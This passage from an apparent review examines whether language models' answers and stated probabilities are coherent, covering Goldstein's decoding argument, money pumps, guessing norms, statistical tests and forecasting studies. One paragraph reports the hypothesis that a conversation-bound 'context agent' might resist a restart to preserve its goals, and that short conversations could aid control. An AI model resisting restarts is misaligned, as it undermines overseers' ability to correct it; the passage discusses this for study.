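| C, A, B | .2 | .2 | 0 | .2 |
| C, B, A | .2 | 0 | 0 | .2 |
| Total | 1 | .6 | .6 | .6 |

(In one place Goldstein's text puts .8 of the probability on rankings with A above B, but his own table gives .6.)

Greedy decoding picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, so the model's choices form a cycle even though every ranking in the table is transitive. If the model would also pay a small amount for each of these swaps, someone could run a money pump by offering the trades repeatedly. With sampling, three independent choices form a cycle 28% of the time, 21.6% in this direction (.6 × .6 × .6) and 6.4% in the other (.4 × .4 × .4).

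Goldstein goes beyond this example when he writes that a sampling model is open to a money pump as soon as it gives some probability to two different rankings. A model that gives probability only to the rankings A-B-C and A-C-B always picks A over the other two. Only its choice between B and C varies, so its choices can never form a cycle.

Whether greedy decoding produces a cycle depends more on how the rankings disagree than on how many there are, although he also writes that a cycle is guaranteed somewhere if the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. Suppose that no ranking with any probability puts B last, perhaps because B is a compromise between A and C. The cycle in the table requires A to beat B. The only remaining ranking with A above B is A-B-C, so it must have more than half the probability. But then A also beats C, so there is no cycle. The same reasoning rules out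 a cycle in the other direction.

Cycles are also fairly rare if nothing is known about the rankings. If every way of dividing the probability among the six possible rankings of three actions is equally likely, greedy choices form a cycle one time in sixteen. Contradictions between claims are much harder to avoid. If the probability is divided at random among ten exclusive possibilities, none of them reaches half about 98% of the time. Goldstein expects logical failures to be widespread, but says the extent of the failures in action is harder to judge because it depends on how far the model's possible rankings agree.

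### Why the picking breaks the agreement

Greedy decoding works like a committee that votes separately on each question. In a committee of five, two members might think the Reds won the football match, two that the Blues won, and one that it was a draw. The committee then votes three to two that the Reds didn't win, three to two that the Blues didn't win, and four to one that somebody won. Each member is consistent, but a different majority decides each vote, and no member holds all three of the committee's opinions.

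The Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician, discovered this problem in elections. In his simplest case, three voters rank the candidates A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Goldstein's rankings are the same kind of case with five voters. Two of them have the ranking A-B-C, and every majority is three to two.

His stated probabilities show another familiar effect of voting. Hypotheses 2 and 3 split their support on A and on B and lose to hypothesis 1, but they combine their support on "A or B" and win.

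Requiring a larger majority doesn't solve the problem, as Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox shows. *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing* (Holguín, 2022) describes a lottery with 100 tickets, each with a 1% chance of winning. It seems reasonable to think of each ticket that it will lose, but one of them has to win. Asked whether a particular ticket will win, a semantically coherent model would give "no" a probability of .99, and asked whether some ticket will win, it would give "yes" a probability of 1. Its most probable answers therefore contradict each other when taken together. If the model were set to output "I'm not sure" unless an answer had a probability above .99, it would avoid this contradiction, but the same problem would return in a lottery with 1,000 tickets, where "no" has a probability of .999 for each ticket. Raising the threshold increases the number of answers needed to produce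 a contradiction, but only a threshold of 1 rules out contradictions.

Goldstein attributes the inconsistency to the difference between choosing an action for its value and choosing the likeliest text, because values and probabilities combine differently. Suppose A is worth $10, B is worth $20, and the two are equally likely. Then learning that one of them will happen is worth $15, the average of the two values, whereas the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two probabilities. This is a good reason not to treat a token probability as a measure of how much the model values an action. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the football example involves no values. Taking the likeliest answer to each question separately is enough to cause inconsistency.

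### Inconsistent guesses and coherent bets

Some philosophers see nothing wrong with giving inconsistent answers to different questions. A more common view, which Goldstein calls the knowledge norm on assertion, is that people should assert only what they know. Nobody can know something false, so a speaker who follows this rule never asserts conflicting claims. But they often have to keep quiet. Someone with the credences in the football example could say nothing about who won, even though they have useful information.

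Defenders of weak assertion think that a speaker may give their best guess. In an example from Mandelkern and Dorst, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" is a natural answer, although it is probably false. They also describe a quiz contestant who admits not knowing when the Seven Years' War began. If the host insists on a guess, the contestant may properly reply that it started in 1760. A model is in much the same position as the contestant when a researcher demands a one-word answer.

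Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain how one set of credences can support conflicting guesses. On their account, a guesser wants to be right but also wants to be informative. The expected value of a guess is

probability of the guess × J^(share of the possible answers that it rules out)

where J is a number of at least 1 that is higher the more the guesser cares about being informative. In their example, Latif will attend Yale with probability .38, Harvard with .30, Stanford with .20 or NYU with .12. Let J be 16. After "Where will he go?", the guess "Yale" rules out three of four answers and scores .38 × 8 = 3.04. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two and scores .68 × 4 = 2.72, and vaguer guesses score less. "Yale" is therefore the best guess. After "Will he go to Yale or not?", both answers rule out half the possibilities, so "Yale" scores .38 × 4 = 1.52 and "not Yale" scores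 .62 × 4 = 2.48. The same person should guess "Yale" in reply to one question and "not Yale" in reply to the other. A semantically coherent model with greedy decoding would do the same.

Holguín accepts this and requires consistency only among the answers to a single question. Suppose James Bond is in London with probability .4 and in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich with probability .2 each. If the question is which city he is in, it is reasonable to think he is in London. If the question is which country, it is reasonable to think he is in Germany. But nobody may think both relative to the same question. Holguín concedes that giving these two answers in a row would sound strange, and that listeners would probably conclude that the speaker thinks London is in Germany.

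Teague objects in *A puzzle about guessing and inquiry* (2024) that this separation of questions conflicts with how people investigate things. A good way to find out where Latif will go is to consider the universities one at a time, which only makes sense if the answers about each university constrain the answer about where he will go. But someone who gave their best guess about each university would rule out all four. The objection matters in practice for language models because users often break a problem into parts and ask about each in turn. They will go wrong if they combine the separate best guesses into one answer.

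Even if weak assertion is right about what people may say, it doesn't cover how they may act. Holguín himself holds that a claim needs more support to be a premise in a decision than to be reasonable to think. Someone with one of 100 lottery tickets can reasonably think that they will lose, but they shouldn't take this for granted when deciding whether to sell the ticket for a penny. Dorst and Mandelkern similarly separate the practical consequences of saying something from the question of which guess is best.

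Acting on guesses as if they were certain can lose money. Someone who was certain of the answers "no", "no" and "yes" in the football example would sell a $100 bet on the Reds for $1 and another on the Blues for $1, then pay $99 for a $100 bet that one of the teams won. They would lose $97 whatever the result.

The same text can therefore be acceptable as a guess but not as a price. When a model answers "30%" to a question about likelihood, a defender of weak assertion can say that it gave its best guess. When "$30" commits the model to a trade, the other figures to which it gave some probability matter too, because they affect what the bet is worth. For this reason, Goldstein rests his case on the bets and the choices, and treats the first two derivations as preparation.

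### Averaging instead of picking

Goldstein contrasts his model with a person who has the same uncertainty about the chances of A and B. This person would neither adopt the likeliest hypothesis nor pick one at random. They would average the hypotheses, weighting each by its probability:

A: .4 × 30% + .3 × 10% + .3 × 20% = 21%

B: .4 × 40% + .3 × 20% + .3 × 10% = 25%

A or B: .4 × 70% + .6 × 30% = 46%

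This follows from the Principal Principle, a rule from the philosopher David Lewis that ties a person's credences to what they believe about objective chances. The averages are coherent, since 21 and 25 make 46. They also account for the $40 loss in the casino. The model paid $30 for the bet on A, which was $9 more than the average justified. It overpaid by $15 for the bet on B and sold the bet on "A or B" for $16 too little.

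The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. Other ways of summarising a set of answers don't have this property. Taking the most frequent answer gives 30, 40 and 30 again. Taking the median, the middle value when the answers are put in order, gives 20, 20 and 30, which don't add up either.

A developer could apply this remedy from outside by asking a model the same question many times and averaging the figures. Goldstein's result is therefore a limit on answers that a decoding method picks one at a time. It doesn't prevent someone from building a coherent forecaster out of a semantically coherent model. In his example, such a system would state 21% for A, an answer to which the model itself gives no probability at all. (Goldstein also considers whether a model could do the averaging internally, and doubts that training would lead to this.)

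If the model samples its prices, a casino that sees all three before deciding what to buy and sell makes about $20 per round on average. If the casino has to decide before seeing them, it makes nothing on average, because the average prices are coherent.

Rankings are harder to average because they don't show how much better one action is than another. One could give an action two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for each last place, then weight the points by the probabilities in the table. In Goldstein's example, A, B and C each score exactly 1. A model that followed these scores would be indifferent among the three and would pay nothing to swap one for another. Changing the points for first place could put one action ahead, but any such scores produce a transitive ranking, because numerical scores can't rank in a cycle.

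### Telling the two explanations apart

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Dutch books and money pumps can extract money from large language models. These losses could come from how answers are picked from the token probabilities, or from conflicts among the probabilities themselves. Goldstein's assumption limits what a coherent model can do, so researchers can use it to distinguish these two explanations.

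Under greedy decoding, the model answers a yes/no question with whichever of "yes" and "no" has more than half of the probability shared between them. Two claims that can't both be true have coherent probabilities only if those probabilities sum to at most 1, so they can't both be above one half. If two greedy yes/no answers contradict each other, the token probabilities must therefore be incoherent. Greedy decoding can produce a contradiction from coherent probabilities only when there are at least three such answers, as in the football example.

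Researchers can test larger sets of answers by sampling each question many times. The share of "yes" answers then approaches the token probability of "yes". If the model is semantically coherent, the shares for two mutually exclusive claims, A and B, must add up to the share for "A or B", apart from chance variation. Probabilities that the model states must also add up on average, because they add up under every hypothesis and averaging preserves this. In Goldstein's example, single answers would usually fail to add up, but the averages would approach 21%, 25% and 46%. With 200 draws per question, the gap between the sum of the first two averages and the third would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A gap of 10 points would therefore show that the token probabilities conflict.

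Choices have their own version of the test. Consider the sum

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A)

Any ranking of the three actions makes either one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A true, because all three together would form a cycle, and so would the reverse of all three. The rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each make two of them true, and the other three rankings each make one true. The probabilities of the three preferences therefore add up to 1 plus the total probability of A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, so their sum must lie between 1 and 2. In Goldstein's example, the sum is .6 + .6 + .6 = 1.8, so a cycle in the greedy answers is compatible with coherent token probabilities. If a model instead expressed each preference 80% of the time, the sum would be 2.4. No distribution over rankings can produce that sum, so the token probabilities themselves would be incoherent.

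This test requires enough draws to rule out chance. With 200 choices per pair, a sum close to 2 has a standard error of about .06, so 2.05 would be weak evidence and 2.2 strong evidence. The draws must also come from the model's unaltered distribution, at a temperature of 1 and without top-k or top-p sampling. A temperature of 0.5 would raise each .6 in Goldstein's example to about .69 and the sum to 2.08, which would wrongly suggest that the token probabilities were incoherent. Researchers also need to vary the order of the options. A model that is indifferent among the three actions but always picks the first one listed would choose A from "A or B", B from "B or C" and C from "C or A", for a sum of 3. Averaging over both orders reduces this to 1.5.

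Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Any three probabilities whose sum lies between 1 and 2 could come from some distribution over rankings, so even a model that answers at random passes. Failing shows that the token probabilities conflict, though picking answers from them may add more contradictions.

Qwen3.8-27B, the open-weight model that Li and colleagues measured, fails the simplest of these tests. In 200 pairs of yes/no questions, it favoured the same answer to a label and to its negation. Greedy decoding cannot produce such contradictions from coherent probabilities.

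## Does the inconsistency remain when a model reasons or remembers its earlier answers?

Goldstein assumes in the derivations that a model divides its probability among rival answers, that its token probabilities are semantically coherent, and that it answers each question immediately in a separate conversation. Real models can violate each of these assumptions, and some violations make their answers consistent.

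### Does training keep the probability divided?

Goldstein gives two reasons why training should keep token probabilities away from 0 and 1. One, which is correct, is that a model in pretraining does best by matching the frequencies in its data. If "yes" follows a question in 40% of the texts, predicting 0.4 gives an average penalty of 0.67, while predicting 0.01 gives 1.85.

His other reason is regularisation, an extra term in the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. He says that in language models this term specifically penalises extreme predictions. But the most common regulariser, weight decay, penalises large weights, which limits extreme predictions only indirectly. The main penalty is lowest for an extreme prediction when the data support it. If "yes" follows a question every time, the best prediction is a probability of 1. Pretraining therefore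 keeps the probability divided between answers only where the training texts give different answers.

Training on rewards has a different effect. If "no" earns more than "yes" on average, a model earns the most by always answering "no". Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and the best probabilities are then proportional to

original probability × exp(average reward ÷ β)

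where a larger β means a stronger penalty. Suppose a developer gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer and trains a model on many questions like those about the football match. "No" is right about the Reds 60% of the time, so it earns .6 on average and "yes" earns .4. With β = 0.05, the probability of "yes" falls from .4 to about .012. The same happens for the Blues, while "yes" to "Did the Reds or the Blues win?" rises from .8 to almost 1.

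The model now puts almost all its probability on one answer to each question, but the inconsistency is worse. It answers "no, no, yes" almost every time, even when it samples, and its token probabilities have become incoherent too. To be consistent, it would have to move all the probability to a single result of the match, and rewarding each answer separately doesn't encourage that.

But rewards can also make stated probabilities more consistent. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best average score when they state their actual credence. In Goldstein's example, the best figures would be the averages, 21% and 25%, which add up to the third average, 46%. Reward training could therefore teach a model to average, which Goldstein doubts it would learn to do. *Revealed Rationality*, by the economist Isaiah Andrews, cites a 2025 experiment that fits this, in which Chandak and colleagues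 trained a model by reinforcement learning on the outcomes of forecasts. The model's exploitable inconsistencies decreased, although the researchers had not targeted them.

Some post-trained models give nearly the same answer every time. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models play simple economic games 100 times each. In one game, the model sets the smallest share of $100 that it would accept from another player. GPT-4o, at a temperature of 1, chose $1 in all 100 runs. If its other answers had a combined probability of 3%, all 100 would be $1 only about one time in twenty. Across all the games, GPT-4o's answers varied about a quarter as much as people's, whereas those of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B varied almost as much as people's. Wang and colleagues did not test base models, so their results can't show whether reward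 training made the answers less varied.

A model's answers can also agree when its probability is split among several possible answers. In *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences that fit more than one rule. For example, 7, 11, 15 continues with 19 under one rule and with 15 under another. They asked for the next number in one conversation and for the rule in another, both at temperature 0. The two answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 82% for GPT-4, compared with 9% to 15% for valid answers picked at random. Yet text-davinci-003, the only one of these models with available token probabilities, usually gave a second correct number a higher probability than any wrong one.

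Some of the mismatches may have arisen in the way Goldstein describes. If a model gives one rule a probability of .4 and two others .3 each, and those two rules both give 19 as the next number, it will name the first rule but write 19. Ordinary mistakes could explain other mismatches, since GPT-4 found the rule for only 59% of the unambiguous sequences.

### Consistent answers from incoherent probabilities

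Goldstein also considers a model that gives up semantic coherence to make its answers consistent. He divides questions into primary and secondary ones. The model assigns probabilities to the answers to primary questions as before, then sets the probabilities for secondary questions to fit the answers it will give to the primary ones.

In the football example, the questions about the Reds and the Blues are primary, and the greedy answer to both is "no". The question "Did the Reds or the Blues win?" is secondary, so the model raises its probability of "no" from .2 to 1, or just to .51, and answers "no" to all three questions. The same method could prevent a cycle of preferences by treating the choices between A and B and between B and C as primary and deriving the choice between A and C from them.

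The primary strings can't just be the ones without words like "or". If exactly one of A, B and C is true and each has a probability of a third, a model that answers "no" about A and B has to answer "yes" about C to be consistent, even though C is as simple a claim as A and B. Goldstein leaves open whether anyone could apply the method to a whole language.

His main objection is that such a model would predict text less well. People who say that the Reds won will usually agree that one of the teams won, so "yes" will be common in the data after the secondary question. If the frequency of "yes" is .8, a model that gives "no" a probability of .51 has an average penalty of 0.71 on that question, compared with 0.50 for a semantically coherent model. If the model gave "no" a probability of 1, the penalty would be infinite whenever "yes" came next.

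But much of this penalty comes from the choice of primary strings. Answering "no" to all three questions means that the match was a draw, which has a probability of only .2. Suppose the model instead picks a winner first, say the Reds, and raises "yes" to the question about them from .4 to .51. The other two greedy answers already fit, so the model answers "yes, no, yes", and its average penalty on the changed question rises by only 0.02. Training can therefore exert only slight pressure against this kind of incoherence. The pressure is stronger when there are more possible results. With ten equally likely results, raising one from .1 to .51 adds 0.38 to the average penalty, and many questions about groups of results would also need adjusting.

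Both versions also depend on greedy decoding. If a model samples from Goldstein's adjusted probabilities, which give "no" to the secondary question a probability of 1, its three answers are consistent only when it answers "no" for both teams. That happens 36% of the time, compared with 46% consistency for the semantically coherent model.

### Writing out the steps

A reasoning model writes text, often at length, before it answers, and every token it writes changes the probabilities of what follows. But in Goldstein's derivations, each answer is chosen by its total probability. This difference matters even if the reasoning is very short.

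In his example with stated probabilities, the model gives .4, .3 and .3 to three hypotheses. Suppose it starts each reply by writing down one hypothesis, with those probabilities, and then gives the figure that follows from it. Each possible final answer has the same total probability as before. For "A or B", the answer 30% still has probability .6 and the answer 70% has .4. But with greedy decoding, the model now writes down hypothesis 1 first and then answers 70%. In the other two conversations it also starts with hypothesis 1, and it answers 30% for A and 40% for B, which add up to the 70% it gave for "A or B".

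This model is semantically coherent, uncertain about the likelihoods, and questioned in separate conversations, but its greedy answers are coherent. Goldstein's argument therefore doesn't extend to models that write something before they answer. The answers are coherent only if the model starts from the same hypothesis each time. If it samples the hypothesis, the figures add up only about 17% of the time, as they did without reasoning.

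A model could do better by writing down all three hypotheses and averaging them. Once the calculation is in the text, a competent model will give nearly all its probability to the correct result, but the hypotheses and their weights can still vary between runs. For example, if the model uses weights of .4, .3 and .3 for A and for "A or B", but .5, .25 and .25 in the conversation about B, it states 21% for A, 27.5% for B and 46% for "A or B". The sum of the first two figures exceeds the third by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 40 points for the original greedy answers.

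The model could also check that its figures add up, but in a separate conversation it doesn't have the other figures. It can work them out again to fit its current answer, but they may not match the ones it gave elsewhere.

*Revealed Rationality* cites results suggesting that reasoning reduces inconsistency but does not eliminate it. Tak and colleagues found that more reasoning improved compliance with the axioms of expected utility, but Paleka and colleagues found substantial inconsistency among forecasts even from models that reasoned at length.

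### Earlier answers in the conversation

If all the questions come in one conversation, the model computes each answer from a text that includes its earlier ones. Suppose it treats those answers as true. If it is first asked whether the Reds won, it answers no. The probability that the Blues won, given that the Reds didn't, is .4 ÷ .6, or about .67, so the model answers that the Blues won, and then that one of the teams won. These answers are consistent, but if the first question had been about the Blues, the model would have answered that the Reds won.

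The three sampled answers also never conflict in this case. Together they describe a Reds win 40% of the time, a Blues win 40% of the time and a draw 20% of the time. In effect, the model samples one result for the whole conversation, whereas in separate conversations it samples a new result for each question.

The order of the questions also affects the model's preferences. In Goldstein's example with rankings, a model first asked to choose between A and B picks A. Among the rankings that remain, B beats C with a probability of two thirds, and the model ends up with A first, B second and C third. If the model is first asked to choose between C and A, it picks C. B then beats A with a probability of two thirds, so A comes last. Both sets of preferences are transitive, but they are nearly opposite.

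Goldstein concludes that a sufficiently powerful model could in principle be coherent within a conversation. He distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, the running text of a conversation. A context agent would get its beliefs and preferences partly from the first answers and would cease to exist when the conversation ended. It might therefore resist a restart, since its successor might not share its goals. He also suggests that short conversations could make models easier to control, because their preferences would have less time to settle and they would remain vulnerable to money pumps.

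He compares this with resolute choice, a theory of how to choose over time. A resolute chooser sticks to an earlier decision even if they now prefer something else. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. After choosing A over B and B over C, they will stay with A when offered C, and so avoid the money pump. It is unclear whether this person now has transitive preferences or still has cyclic ones but doesn't act on them because of their earlier choices. Goldstein raises the same question about language models. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour as long as the person or model remembers the earlier choices. A model loses that memory in a new conversation, so someone who starts a new conversation for each trade can still exploit the cycle.

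The model also has to notice what its earlier answers imply. Bartsch and colleagues showed models the rule and the number that the models had given earlier and asked whether the two were consistent. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to call inconsistent pairs consistent, while GPT-4 underestimated its own consistency. These are old models, and newer ones may judge this better.

Earlier answers can also have too much influence. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines what happens when a model's answers to a question are repeatedly added to its text. Coherence requires the model's probabilities to form a martingale, which means that the expected next value equals the current one. Suppose "yes" has a probability of .6. If this rises to .7 after the model says "yes" and falls to .45 after it says "no", the average is .6 × .7 + .4 × .45 = .6, as required. If it instead became .9 after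 "yes" and .5 after "no", the average would be .74. The model would then grow more confident on average just from seeing its own answers, which contain no new information about the world. According to *Revealed Rationality*, *From Drift to Coherence* found violations of this requirement, and further training on a measure of self-consistency reduced them.

Wang and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of memory. They had models divide 100 points between two investments, or between themselves and another person, in 25 rounds with different rates of return. They calculated the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which is 1 if a single utility function could explain all the choices. A score of .95 means the contradictions disappear if a choice counts as evidence of a preference only over alternatives that would have used at most 95% of the budget.

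| Average CCEI | Investments, one round at a time | Investments, all 25 in one prompt | Sharing, one round at a time | Sharing, all 25 in one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | .999 | .994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | .999 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .953 | .841 | .968 | .756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | .980 | .739 | .994 | .889 |

The small models chose much less consistently when they got all the questions at once. Wang and colleagues suggest that this format gives less support to step-by-step reasoning. Memory alone can't explain the difference, because the models could use their earlier answers in both conditions. A model that writes 25 answers in one reply has the first 24 in its text when it writes the last. A direct test of memory's effect would need a third condition with a new conversation for every round.

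### The weights, the conversation and the character

When a test asks each question in a new conversation, the same weights produce each answer from a different text. Inconsistent answers reveal a fault in an agent only if there is an agent that extends across those conversations. On the context-agent view, the test compares several short-lived agents that couldn't see each other's answers.

Goldstein connects this view with an account by Shanahan and colleagues (2023), who think of a dialogue model as a device that plays characters. They don't ascribe one fixed psychology to it because its behaviour differs so much between prompts. On this account, each of the hypotheses in the earlier examples could belong to a different character, and a new conversation might bring a new character.

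*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) objects that comparisons with roleplay usually presuppose an underlying agent. An actor who plays Hamlet has beliefs that Hamlet doesn't, such as how the play ends. If a language model has no such beliefs, the comparison doesn't explain what chooses the character's words. This is a good reason not to treat the comparison as a full theory of the model's mind. The comparison can still help design a test, since a model prompted to play an optimist should give different forecasts from one prompted to play a pessimist.

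*Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster assessing the weather, and testing coherence only within that role. This avoids mistaking a change of role for incoherence. However, a short description fits many characters, so two conversations with the same prompt could produce one forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 30% and another who puts it at 60%. If every contradiction counts as a change of character, no test across conversations could find a fault. Users who ask for the same advice on different days will also want the answers to agree, regardless of how we explain the model's characters.

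Roles might also affect consistency within a batch. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) instructed OpenAI's o1-mini to act as a basic agent, a biotechnology expert or an economist, and gave each role the 25-round budget task 100 times. The basic agent's CCEI averaged .916, the economist's .298 and the biotechnology expert's .127. Wen concludes that specialisation makes choices less rational.

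This conclusion may be wrong for several reasons. The basic agent violated the underlying consistency axiom 99 times, the economist 100 times and the biotechnology expert 88 times, so by this measure the basic agent did no better. A score of .127 is also remarkably low. An agent could get a similar score by always putting all its points into the investment that pays less. For example, if one investment pays ten times as much as the other, and they swap places between two rounds, this agent scores .1. An expert's priorities do not obviously lead to such choices, and a mistake in processing the data could also produce such a low score.

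The figures that Wen quotes for comparison are also doubtful. They come from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which reports that GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people did. Wen's table shows the opposite, with .873 for GPT and .960 for people.

Two other experiments found that roles had little or no effect on consistency. Chen and colleagues varied the age, sex, education and ethnicity that they assigned to GPT-3.5, and its scores barely changed. Wang and colleagues did the same with four newer models and added occupations, including mathematician, with detailed lists of duties. None of the roles significantly changed any model's consistency. Roles did often change the models' choices in the economic games, so the instructions did have some effect.

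The experiments may also have differed in whether the model could see its earlier choices. Wang and colleagues kept those choices in the conversation when they tested roles. Wen started each "round of experiments" in a new thread so that earlier conversations wouldn't influence it, but it is unclear whether a round was one decision or a set of 25. If it was one decision, the lack of memory could partly explain the frequent violations, including the basic agent's.

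### What the architecture guarantees

Goldstein writes that a language model is "architecturally guaranteed" to violate the probability axioms. The architecture does guarantee something narrower. Two separate conversations have the same weights but no access to each other's random draws. If a model samples its answer to a yes/no question and ends up with "yes" with probability p, then asking twice produces conflicting answers with probability

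2 × p × (1 − p)

This is 48% when p is .4, about 2% when p is .99, and zero only when p is 0 or 1. The result doesn't depend on semantic coherence, and it also applies to reasoning models if p is the probability that the whole process ends in "yes".

A model's answers are not guaranteed to conflict under greedy decoding, which always gives the same answer to the same text if the computation is exact. A model that starts from the same hypothesis in every conversation can give consistent greedy answers even though its probability remains divided. Conflict is also not guaranteed within a single conversation, where the model can fit each answer to the earlier ones. In both cases, the model's training and how people use it determine whether its answers conflict.

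## How coherent are the probabilities that models state?

Anyone can ask a chatbot to state a probability, even when its provider hides the token probabilities, so most of the evidence on the leading companies' models concerns stated probabilities. Because hardly any set of stated probabilities is perfectly coherent, comparing models requires a score for how incoherent each set is.

### Scoring incoherence by the loss it guarantees

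Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that, for any finite list of events, a Dutch book against an agent's probabilities exists if and only if those probabilities violate the probability axioms, meaning that no single probability distribution over the possible outcomes matches all of them.

In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews turns this theorem into a score, the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against the agent when all the stakes together total at most $1:

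L = max over stakes b of [ min over outcomes of the sum of bᵢ × (1ᵢ − pᵢ) ], with |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and 1ᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys a bet from the agent if the stake is positive and sells one to the agent if it is negative. A computer can find the best stakes quickly by linear programming, a standard method for maximising under linear constraints. The score is 0 if and only if the probabilities are coherent.

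In Goldstein's example, a model states 30% for A, 40% for B and 30% for "A or B", where A and B can't both be true. The bettor's best plan is to sell the model bets on A and B and buy a bet on "A or B" from it, with a third of the total stake on each event.

| Outcome | From selling A | From selling B | From buying "A or B" | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | −.233 | +.133 | +.233 | .133 |
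| B is true | +.100 | −.200 | +.233 | .133 |
| Neither is true | +.100 | +.133 | −.100 | .133 |

The guaranteed profit is .4 ÷ 3, or about 13 cents per dollar staked. This is the same trade as in the casino, where the model lost $40 on three $100 bets.

The score also measures how far the answers are from coherence. The figures for A and B add up to .7, which is .4 more than the figure for "A or B". Lowering the first two by .133 each and raising the third by .133 gives .167, .267 and .433, so the first two now add up to the third, allowing for rounding. Three smaller changes could not close the gap of .4. In general, L is the smallest number for which the answers can be made coherent by changing each by at most L. For a claim and its negation, L is half the difference between the sum of their probabilities and 1, so stated probabilities of 70% and 60% score .15.

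Because de Finetti's theorem holds in both directions, this score covers everything that the axioms imply about the listed events. A model that passes would therefore pass any other coherence test on the same answers. Studies that check only some relations, such as negation, can miss other inconsistencies. But the score treats a gap between 1% and 11% like a gap between 50% and 60%, although moving from 1% to 11% multiplies the odds by about 12 and moving from 50% to 60% multiplies them by 1.5.

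Few studies have used it so far. Li and colleagues cite an audit called Jevify, which covers 4,749 families of related questions. It reports a sure loss of .081 for Jev, the commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and .141 to .205 for open-weight language models without special tuning.

### A pull towards 50%

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all now several generations old. They used 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather on a random day in England in 2025. For each pair, the models gave separate probabilities for the single events and for combinations such as "rainy and cold" or "rainy but not cold", and had to reply with only a number.

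Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that must be zero if the answers are coherent. Two of them are:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B)

In earlier experiments, sums of people's probability estimates averaged about zero when they had as many added terms as subtracted ones. Sums with one extra added term were too high, and sums with two extra were too high by about twice as much. All four models showed this pattern, though the larger model in each family deviated less.

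A theory of human judgement called the Bayesian Sampler predicts it. On this theory, people estimate a probability by imagining N cases and counting how often the event happens, then adjust the result towards 50% because they know that a few cases can mislead. If θ is the underlying probability and β is the strength of the adjustment, then

average answer = (N × θ + β) ÷ (N + 2β)

If N is 8 and β is 1, coherent underlying probabilities of .3 for A, .4 for "B but not A" and .7 for "A or B" become answers of .34, .42 and .66. The first two answers add up to .76, which is .10 more than the third. Every answer contains the same extra .1, so the extras cancel in any identity that adds as many probabilities as it subtracts. The answers for a claim and its negation still sum to 1 (.34 for A and .66 for "not A"), so a test that used only negation would miss this fault.

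Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a temperature of 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, so plotting variance against the mean gives an upside-down U. People's answers show the same pattern, and the Bayesian Sampler predicts it. This is weak support for the theory, because answers between 0% and 100% can't vary much if their average is close to either end. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise corrupts the imagined cases, fits the models' answers as well. Their argument that next-token training would lead to something like the Bayesian Sampler is a conjecture that assumes, among other things, that models truthfully report an underlying probability. The pull towards 50% describes the errors well, but its cause is less clear.

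If the models had drawn coherent hypotheses at random, as in Goldstein's example, the errors would have gone in both directions and each sum would have averaged zero. Instead, the sums with extra pluses stayed above zero on average at a temperature of 1. In the first version of the paper, Zhu and Griffiths reported that these averages were slightly further from zero than at a temperature of 0. Picking answers from coherent token probabilities can't produce this result, so the probabilities that the models gave to different figures must already have conflicted.

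*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), a review that Zhu and Griffiths co-wrote, cautions that such failures may reflect how a question is phrased or how the test works rather than a lack of ability.

Newer models do better on simple relations. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested whether models ever rate "A and B" as more probable than A. In English, Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. The same five models were less reliable when the probability of an effect should have kept moving in one direction as its cause got stronger. They got between 28% and 33% of those comparisons wrong, though the comparisons test knowledge of the causes as well as coherence. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its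 opposite summed to almost exactly 1. For the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B, the sums of stated probabilities differed from 1 by .122 on average.

### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

Coherence tests are especially useful for forecasts, because nobody can yet check whether a forecast about 2028 is right. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's early reasoning models. They took questions from prediction markets and news articles, generated logically related versions, and asked the models to forecast each one separately. Most models answered 5,000 sets of questions covering ten logical relations.

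Their main measure is also a guaranteed profit, but trades change the prices. The model's forecasts are the opening prices of an automated market. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q earns ln(q ÷ p) dollars if the claim is true and ln((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p)) if it is false. If a model gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, the trader can move the prices to about 45% and 55% and make one cent whether the claim is true or not. If the forecasts are 89% and 1%, their sum is also ten points away from 100%, but the trader makes about six cents, because a small error matters more for a forecast near 0% or 100%.

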